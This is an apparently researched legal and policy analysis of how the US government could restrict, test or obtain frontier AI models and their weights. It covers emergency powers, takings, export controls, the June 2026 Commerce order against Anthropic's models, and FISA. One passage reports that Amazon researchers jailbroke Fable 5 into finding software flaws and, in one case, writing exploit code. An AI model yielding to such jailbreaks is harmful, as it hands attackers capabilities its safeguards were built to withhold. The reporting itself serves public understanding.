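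IEEPA also works better for freezing property than for acquiring it. A 2001 amendment allows confiscation, but only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only of property belonging to foreigners the president finds responsible. Government lawyers might argue that the power to "direct and compel" any "transfer" includes a transfer to the government. Larkfield would answer that Congress had no reason to write a narrow confiscation clause if the general words already allowed confiscation.

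Under an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, the president cannot use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it in blocking restrictions on TikTok. Whether a file of weights counts as informational material is an open question, because weights resemble a published work in some ways and a machine in others. The exemption would be most useful to a developer that wanted to publish its weights abroad, and offers little protection against a demand to hand them over inside the country. It also does not cover material that falls under certain export controls.

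Any broad reading of IEEPA must now be consistent with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had used the act in February and April 2025 to impose tariffs on most imports, arguing that the power to "regulate" importation included the power to tax it. Six justices rejected this argument on 20 February 2026. "Those words cannot bear such weight," Chief Justice John Roberts wrote. He reasoned that no other statute used "regulate" to mean tax, that Congress had always been explicit when it delegated tariff powers, and that the other verbs in IEEPA's list of powers concerned sanctions and the control of foreign trade.

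Only three of the six, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, and they saw no exception to it for emergency laws. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. A developer fighting a seizure therefore cannot count on a majority to apply the doctrine, but six justices would probably read an old emergency law closely. The Court also described *Dames & Moore* as "exceedingly narrow" (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers*, 2026), which weakens the best precedent for a seizure without a statute.

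The ruling protects developers less than it might seem to. Roberts relied heavily on the fact that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. An order to transfer property is much closer to IEEPA's verbs than a tariff is, so a dispute over weights would mostly be about whether there is a foreign interest in them. The tariffs also stayed in force for about a year because the lower courts suspended their own rulings during the appeal. A court can order refunds of a tariff, but it may not be able to reverse the disclosure of weights.

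### Paying for a copied file

Even if a court finds that the government had the authority to act, the developer can still claim compensation for a taking. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment's requirement of just compensation can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency could use the data to judge competitors' applications and could disclose it to the public. The Court reasoned that a trade secret consists largely of the right to keep others out, so disclosure can destroy it.

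Monsanto won only in part. Between 1972 and 1978 the law had promised confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret, and breaking that promise could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, because it then knew how the agency might use the data and chose to apply anyway. A state could use the same reasoning to require weights as a condition of a licence and call the handover a voluntary exchange. The Court limited that argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, by refusing to treat ordinary commercial sales as a government benefit for which a company must give up its property in return.

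*Monsanto* also established that an owner cannot get an injunction against a taking if a law authorises it and the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The steel companies could get one because no law authorised Truman's seizure. Whether a developer could block a seizure of its weights would therefore depend almost entirely on whether a valid statute authorised it. If one did, the government could take the weights first and compensate the developer later.

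Patents work in a similar way under 28 U.S.C. 1498. If the government uses a patented invention without permission, or has a contractor use it, the owner can claim "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims but cannot stop the use. A state running a copied model could therefore use the developer's patented methods too. The section does not help the state obtain anything secret, because patents are public.

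The sum would be hard to fix. Courts normally award fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and measure it by what the owner lost, whatever the government gained. Developers of secret frontier models seldom sell the weights outright, so there are few prices to compare. The owner also still has the file. Suppose that Larkfield spent $500 million on training, expects $1.2 billion in profit from its other customers over the next two years, and would have charged the ministry $60 million a year for hosted access. A court might award:

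- the lost fees, 2 × $60 million = $120 million;
- the cost of training a replacement, $500 million; or
- the whole remaining commercial value, $1.2 billion, if the copy leaks and rivals can use it.

If the risk of a leak were one in ten, a buyer might add a tenth of $1.2 billion to the lost fees and arrive at $240 million. The parties would not agree on that risk, because it depends on security that the government would not want to describe in court. The government could also argue that Larkfield lost only the ministry's business, because its other sales continued as before.

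The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Orders last a year, officials can renew them, and violators can be imprisoned. The inventor can claim compensation for damage the order causes. The act can stop a developer from disclosing a training method it tries to patent, but it does not cover weights the developer never tries to patent, and it does not give officials a copy of them.

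### Nexperia

In 2025 the Netherlands tried a lighter form of emergency control over Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia supplies simple components for cars and consumer electronics. In December 2024 the United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies. On 30 September 2025 it extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, according to Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025).

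The same day, the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. According to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), he believed that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity, and he wanted to ensure that Europe could get the company's products in an emergency. He could invoke the act alone, and the public learned of it only on 12 October. The company could ask a court to review the order but had to obey it in the meantime.

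The order let Karremans block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business or the supply of its chips (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). For a year, Nexperia needed approval to move parts of the business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions (Saha, *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia*, 2025). The state took no shares, factories, chips or designs, and normal production could continue.

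A court went further than the minister. Nexperia's European directors had applied to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes. In early October it suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and moved all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but cannot vote them. According to the court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, the judges acted in the company's interests and gave the minister's order no weight. Legally, the state never controlled Nexperia. Beijing may have found the separation between court and minister less convincing, since the two measures came about a week apart and worked toward the same end.

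China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its Dongguan plant, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers soon faced shortages. After talks with China, and a trade deal between Washington and Beijing, Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, ending a veto that had lasted seven weeks. Nexperia still had to tell the minister about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

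The court's measures outlasted the minister's. On 11 February 2026 (Dutch News, *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026), the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept the measures in place. By then the company had split. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries and booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, more than half its $2.04 billion revenue (Evertiq, *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units*, 2026). The Chinese side found other wafer suppliers and restarted the Dongguan plant, and a Chinese court froze more than €270 million of Nexperia's interests in China, as IO+'s *Chinese rechtbank bevriest €270 miljoen aan Nexperia-belangen* (2026) reported in September.

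Nexperia is suing Wingtech, its Chinese arm and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026) reported that the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech and its leadership on 11 November to stop interfering. The penalties can reach €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court's appointees are looking for investors to take a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

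No court has decided whether a weight file would be "goods" under the Dutch act, but Karremans used the act to keep know-how in the country as well as chips. Similar orders against a foreign-owned AI developer would stop its owner from moving the model abroad and let the state learn where copies went, but would not give the state a copy. Nexperia's two halves had a reason to negotiate because each lacked something the other made. If an AI company split with the weights on servers in both countries, each side would have the whole model and less reason to negotiate.

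### Proposals to nationalise AI companies

Some people want the American government to go further than a veto. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the government would be running its own project to build superhuman AI, because no start-up could protect such a technology from foreign spies. He expected companies to join under contract, more or less willingly, and did not think the government would need to expropriate them. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

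Taking over a developer outright would in practice need a new law. The plant statutes allow temporary possession, IEEPA allows a freeze, and the Supreme Court has rejected the idea that a president can go further on his own authority. Congress would also have to fund fair compensation. Investors valued the largest developers at hundreds of billions of dollars each by early 2026, so compensation for even one would take up a large part of a year's defence budget. Buying a stake by agreement is cheaper. In August 2025 the government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel without having to prove an emergency, mostly by converting grants it had already promised.

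Some objections would remain under any statute. Rose Hadshar, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the leading developers would give a small group too much power, with no rival to check it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would see an American crash programme as a bid for dominance and might sabotage it. Supporters can answer that a race between private companies is also dangerous, and that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. Jackson's concern in 1952 was that a president who can take over an industry by declaring an emergency has a reason to declare one. That concern is narrower, but it also applies to the supporters' plan.

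## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic and early government testing

A single letter from officials can stop a developer from offering a model, whereas seizing the model would mean a long legal fight. Anthropic received such a letter about its two newest models from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, which is good at finding security flaws in software, only to selected organisations. Three days before the letter, it had launched Claude Fable 5, the public version, with extra safeguards against hacking. The company now needed a licence to export either model anywhere in the world, or to let any foreign national use it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being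 diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Within hours, it switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The immediate cause was a jailbreak, a method of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had found a way to make Fable 5 look for software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code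 and fix it, and said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do as much. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that by the end of the month Anthropic had acknowledged that, in one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

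Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that blocked the behaviour described in Amazon's report and sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It had also agreed to look for security risks proactively, as DW reported, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke these commitments.

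### Whether using a model exports it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It normally publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check whether theirs are on it. The bureau can act faster with an is-informed letter, which it uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence to export a named item. The bureau had regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but it had never used one to cut off all foreigners worldwide.

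Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the 2018 act (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The second, a section of the bureau's regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.22), lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This was an odd basis for an order that also covered British and Canadian users.

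Both provisions apply only to an export or a later transfer of something already exported. The simplest export is sending an item abroad. A company also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country, so an engineer in California who gives secret chip designs to a Chinese colleague on a work visa has legally exported them to China. For Lutnick's order to work against ordinary users, a model had to be controlled technology, and answering a user's prompt had to count as exporting or releasing it.

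Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, wrote that model weights fit export law most clearly because they are the technology itself. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the weight files has probably received a release of that technology. But an ordinary user of Fable 5 has only hosted access and never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

The bureau's past positions support this objection. In 2016 it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, it said that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use. The House would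 have had little reason to pass it if the bureau already had that power.

Commerce could respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A rival who does this gets part of what the weights contain without receiving the file. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of doing it. On this argument, a foreign lab with a Fable 5 account is slowly extracting the technology, so giving it access amounts to a release.

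Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer runs. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The paper argues that the possibility of distillation likewise should not make a chat with a model a controlled release. The comparison only addresses the claim about foreigners inside the United States, though, because sending object code abroad can still be an export.

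Rozenshtein raised another theory, that the model's answers are the exports. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another controlled item. An answer that supplies part of a hacking tool might qualify, and the user has clearly received it. This theory avoids the problem that the weights never move. But it would justify a ban on all use of the model only if Anthropic's filters could not block dangerous answers. Otherwise, it would justify a ban only on those answers. Lutnick's letter also named the models but no item that their answers would help someone build.

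The department might have had a firmer basis for the order if model weights had been on the control list. The Biden administration added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May, saying it stifled innovation. Even that rule would not have covered remote use of a model, because it controlled only the weights.

### The case for the order

David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the letter. By his account, as Rozenshtein describes it, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic showed officials a jailbreak serious enough to help make a cyberweapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and it refused. Sacks presented the letter as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

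This argument has some merit, because writing a general rule means publishing a draft and inviting comments, which takes months, and a hacker with a working jailbreak could act sooner. Mayer Brown called the order's scope unprecedented but accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's concern a factual basis. Rozenshtein thought the order's legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the one behind the supply chain risk designation.

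Some facts fit the defence of the order less well. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its launch and approved it, though officials could reply that they had not yet seen Amazon's findings. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon, which made the order look more like a continuation of the earlier quarrel. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The dispute was over how much Fable 5 helped an attacker who already had other public models, and outsiders have had little evidence to judge this.

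### Why no court ruled on it

Anthropic complied the same evening and started negotiating. The legal challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a start-up that builds litigation software on Anthropic's models and has employees in Canada. It sued in Washington on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the act, and that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

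Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once it had its access back, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. The next challenge may end the same way, because the government can lift an order shortly before a judge rules. The 2018 act also exempts the bureau's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a company has to argue that officials went beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they acted unreasonably. Violating an order so as to challenge it in court would be reckless, because a wilful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and, for individuals, twenty years in prison.

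An is-informed letter is easy for the government to issue because the Commerce Secretary can sign it alone, without a judge or a declared emergency. It takes effect on delivery. The letter is private, but the recipient may disclose it, so Anthropic could announce it publicly that night.

### From a ban to early access

The order gave the government no use of either model and no copy of any weights, but it did give officials bargaining leverage. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that when Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic announced it would give designated government partners expanded early access to its models for independent evaluation.

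Governments already had some early access to models, but only with the companies' consent. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements letting what is now the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test major models before and after release. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's staff, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards.

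President Trump's executive order of 2 June proposed a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with the developer's trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Public release normally follows partner access, so the total delay before release could be longer than 30 days. The government would decide which models the framework covered through a classified benchmarking process, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Agencies had 60 days to set up the framework.

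A clause in the order begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a licensing or preclearance requirement. This means only that the section does not itself create such a power. It does not stop the Commerce Department from using a power granted elsewhere, and ten days later Lutnick relied on the 2018 act. Fenwick, a law firm, read the order as barring any mandatory licensing, which goes further than the clause does.

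OpenAI then showed how a voluntary system could work. On 26 June, with Fable 5 still off, it previewed its GPT-5.6 models, releasing them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had asked for this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". OpenAI described the limits as short-term, and the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

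The Center for American Progress paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events add up to licensing without a statute. The Democratic-leaning think tank points out that the government now decides when a leading model comes out, who gets it first and what standard it has to meet. Adam Conner, who wrote the paper, grants that no single step amounts to licensing. He worries that a president could secretly favour a political ally or a developer in which the president's family had invested, and he imagines one party getting a new model before an election while the other waits.

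OpenAI's cooperation is hard to call voluntary, because the official who requested it could ban the product. No law required OpenAI to have the government's permission, so it was free to refuse, but it had watched Anthropic lose its two best models overnight and could not know whether it would receive a similar letter. Cooperating may also have partly suited OpenAI, because a staged release lets defenders fix flaws before attackers get the model.

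Both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and pressed for a written procedure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But Anthropic has said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and Dario Amodei had called for such a power days before Lutnick's letter arrived, with outside assessment and protection against political favouritism. The companies got a framework, which the administration reportedly finished in early August and did not publish. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. If it did, Britain's institute could lose access it had before.

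The framework does not cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). That limits what early testing can achieve, because a developer in another country can publish comparable weights without first showing them to the US government.

### What the testers receive

By early December, neither the government nor the developers had said whether testers get a copy of the weights or only hosted use. Anthropic's phrase "early access" could mean either. Hosted use is more likely for most testing, since it leaves the developer in control of the weights.

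There is less reason to assume this for secret work. Intelligence officials may not want to send classified prompts to a company's servers, because the prompts could reveal the systems they hope to attack or protect. They would have good reason to ask for a model that runs on a government network, as Anthropic had already provided with Claude Gov. Whether such a tester may copy, open or retrain the model would depend on terms the public has not seen.

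VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking and eavesdropping service, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public had known. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them, and he likened the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or the legal authority. If the report is right, the government's informal veto is much broader than the June dispute suggested, and developers are giving access where a refusal might never become public.

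### The autumn warnings and the cryptography request

In October, Emil Michael told The Information that the government would use export controls and other executive tools to check companies that did not work with it (*Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Michael was the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic in the winter, and by then he was also a member of the president's task force on superintelligence. His statement goes beyond Lutnick's stated reason in June, which was the risk that a foreign military would misuse a particular model. A control would be easier to attack in court as a pretext if a company could show that the government imposed it to punish non-cooperation.

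Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials next asked them to pause this research, partly because they feared that China would steal the results.

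VandeHei thought it unclear whether all the companies had complied. But Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two people told Reuters all three had paused their AI-powered cryptography research, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit what commercial users could do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

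The first-look rule is the one that would compel access, specifically to information about a model's discoveries. That information could be valuable to the NSA even without the weights. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could use a newly found weakness before other governments knew to repair it.

The companies replied on 5 December in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had promptly reported weaknesses in some widely used cryptography to the government, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and wrote that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, a point they credited to the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser.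 Altman sounded more accommodating the next day, when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, at a time when Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind. Officials could answer that even a short lead gives banks and other users time to change their encryption. That argument supports a brief pause better than permanent clearance rules, which would also shut out many of the companies' own foreign researchers.

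### Access under three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these requests with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models, but they differ in how much access officials would have to a model.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act provides for evaluations but does not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so the developer would have to give the regulator the access it needed to decide or keep the model off the market. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could presumably follow a model during its development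 and might study its weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy. Under any of the three, an important question is whether the regulator could require access to the weights when it could not answer its questions with prompts alone. That power would be closer to the one the European Union already has.

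## FISA directives and national security letters

Officials would use the powers in all three bills more or less openly. The government can also collect information in secret under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 and the laws that authorize national security letters, which the FBI sends to phone and internet companies. Congress wrote these laws to collect records and communications about particular people. An American developer's own weights fall outside nearly all of them, although people who discuss AI and national security often assume that Washington could already use them to take a developer's weights and needs no new law. A foreign developer that stores its weights on American servers is much more exposed.

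### Letters for customer records

A national security letter (NSL) is an FBI demand for certain customer records that doesn't need a judge's approval. Under 18 U.S.C. 2709, the FBI can require phone and internet companies to hand over subscriber information, toll billing records (who called whom, when and for how long) and "electronic communication transactional records", which are roughly the equivalent for email. The head of an FBI field office can sign a letter after certifying that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. The letter must identify a specific person, account or similar target. Other statutes let the FBI demand financial and credit records in the same way. The FBI issued between 8,865 and 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency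 Report* (2026).

Model weights are not among the records the statute lists, because they do not record any customer's dealings with the company. Users' prompts are not covered either, because they are the content of messages, which investigators normally need a warrant to obtain. Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2008 that the FBI could not go beyond the listed categories. The FBI sought explicit authority to obtain browsing histories, but a 2016 Senate amendment granting it fell two votes short. Since the FBI sought a new law for browsing histories, it would have difficulty arguing that the existing one covers weights.

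The FBI can attach a gag order to a national security letter by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's life. The recipient may still tell its lawyers and the employees it needs to comply. Under 18 U.S.C. 3511, the recipient can ask a federal court to cancel the demand as unreasonable, oppressive or unlawful. It can also object to the gag, and the government then has 30 days to ask a judge to uphold the gag. Anyone who breaks a gag order to obstruct an investigation risks up to five years in prison.

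### Business records

FISA's business records power was once far broader. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, for orders to produce "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. A disk holding model weights is a tangible thing, so any dispute would have been about relevance. The court interpreted relevance broadly, accepting from 2006 that the phone records of nearly all Americans were relevant to terrorism investigations. A federal appeals court rejected this reading in 2015, and Congress banned bulk collection the same year.

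The broad power lapsed on 15 March 2020, except for investigations that had started by then and offences that had begun or occurred by then. In all other cases the FBI can obtain records only from hotels and similar businesses, physical storage facilities, vehicle rental companies, and common carriers such as airlines. It must also show specific facts suggesting that the person in the records is a foreign power or its agent. An AI developer is none of these businesses. An official might call a data centre a storage facility, but the order would cover only the facility's records about a customer, not the things the customer keeps there.

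The surviving part of the old power might still be used to obtain weights in a few cases. Suppose the FBI began investigating a foreign spy service in 2018, and the same service is now trying to steal the model of Larkfield, the invented American developer. Agents could ask for any tangible thing relevant to the 2018 case. Larkfield's access logs would plainly qualify. The agents would find it harder to explain why they needed the weights, because they could check whether a stolen copy matched by using a digital fingerprint of the file computed by Larkfield. The power is also rarely used. ODNI counted three business records orders in 2025, none of them under the narrower rules.

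### Section 702 directives

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers the content of messages. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification describing the foreign intelligence they want and their rules for choosing targets and handling the results. The surveillance court can approve it for up to a year. Analysts then choose the targets without going back to a judge. Each target must be a foreigner whom they reasonably believe to be abroad and expect to have or receive foreign intelligence. ODNI estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, about a fifth more than in 2024. FISA treats a company incorporated in the United States as an American, so Larkfield could not be a target itself.

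An AI developer could receive a FISA directive, a secret order to help collect a target's communications. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence can order a provider to give "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition", to keep the work secret and to disturb its own service as little as possible. The government pays the prevailing rate, and the law protects the provider from customer lawsuits over its compliance. A provider can ask the surveillance court to change or cancel the directive, and the court is supposed to rule on a serious petition within about a month. If a provider refuses to comply, the government can ask the same court for an order, and disobeying that order is contempt.

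Most AI developers with outside customers are probably providers under Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the definition covers phone carriers, messaging services, and companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. Hosted access to a model is processing over a network. Larkfield might have a better argument that it isn't a provider if only its own researchers used the model.

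In 2022 a company asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to set aside a directive on the ground that it was not a provider, and the government did not dispute its account of the facts (*2022 FISC ECSP Opinion*, 2023). The company won, and an appeals court agreed. The published opinions do not name it, but The New York Times later reported that the case concerned a data centre for cloud computing. In April 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include "any other service provider who has access to equipment" that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that the change reached "a dizzying range" of companies. The Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the kind of company in the 2022 case, but that promise would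 be hard to enforce in court.

The change matters most to the cloud companies that rent servers to AI developers. The government could, in principle, direct a cloud company to collect a target's conversations with a model, and the developer might never know. How much the cloud company could read would depend on whether the developer had encrypted the data.

Suppose an analyst selects the email address of a purchasing officer at a foreign weapons company, who uses it to log in to Larkfield. Larkfield would have to hand over the officer's prompts, uploaded documents and the model's replies, probably including any older conversations it had kept. These could be valuable because people paste contracts, code and half-finished plans into chatbots. But the government could not make Larkfield search all its customers' conversations for mentions of the officer, because since 2024 the law has barred,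 without exception, the collection of messages that mention a target but are not to or from them.

### Whether the weights could be necessary

The duty to assist covers only what is "necessary to accomplish the acquisition", meaning the collection of the target's information. Larkfield can deliver the officer's conversations without giving anyone the model. The duty is therefore much narrower than the one in China's law, which is worded as a general obligation to help the intelligence services.

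A government lawyer could argue that the weights were necessary if, for example, Larkfield stored old conversations as numbers that only its model could turn back into text. Larkfield would answer that it can run the model itself and hand over the text. The government might reply that the directive must protect the secrecy of the collection, so Larkfield's staff cannot see which conversations interest it. That argument is slightly better, but providers already know which accounts they are collecting from, and the government can give a few of their employees security clearances. The government would also have to explain why it needed to keep the weights afterwards.

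The argument changes if the target owns a customised model. Some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, and may store the result as a small file of changes to the original weights. If the purchasing officer had customised a model this way, a directive for the contents of the account might well cover it. The file would be useless without Larkfield's original model, so analysts might ask Larkfield to let them send questions to the customised version. No published ruling settles whether that would count as help with collecting information or as a separate demand to use the product.

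Foreign developers have much weaker protection. Suppose a state-backed laboratory abroad keeps a backup of its unreleased model with an American cloud company. The laboratory can be a target because it is a foreign entity outside the United States, and the cloud company is a provider. The file would also have to count as foreign intelligence information, which includes information about a foreign power or territory that relates to American national defence. A military model would easily qualify, and officials could probably make a case for others. The directive would then cover the weights as the target's stored data, and whether they were necessary would hardly be an issue. The laboratory could defeat the demand by encrypting the backup with a key that the cloud company did not have. No such case is public, and this reading is based only on the text of the law.

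### Searching a foreign agent's property

FISA also allows secret physical searches, which could give the government a copy of an American developer's weights. The government must show the surveillance court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target owns, uses or possesses the property to be searched, will soon do so, or is sending or receiving it. The definition of a search includes the "reproduction" of information, so agents can copy a file without taking the original. The court can also order a landlord or custodian to help and to keep the search secret.

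If one of Larkfield's engineers worked for a foreign intelligence service and took the weights home on a disk, the FBI could get a FISA order to search the engineer's home and copy the disk. The FBI would then have the model without having asked Larkfield for it. FISA's rules on handling the results mostly protect information about Americans, and they would limit what agencies could do with the file. But the order's purpose would be to gather intelligence about the spy, and running the model for the Pentagon would be hard to connect to that purpose.

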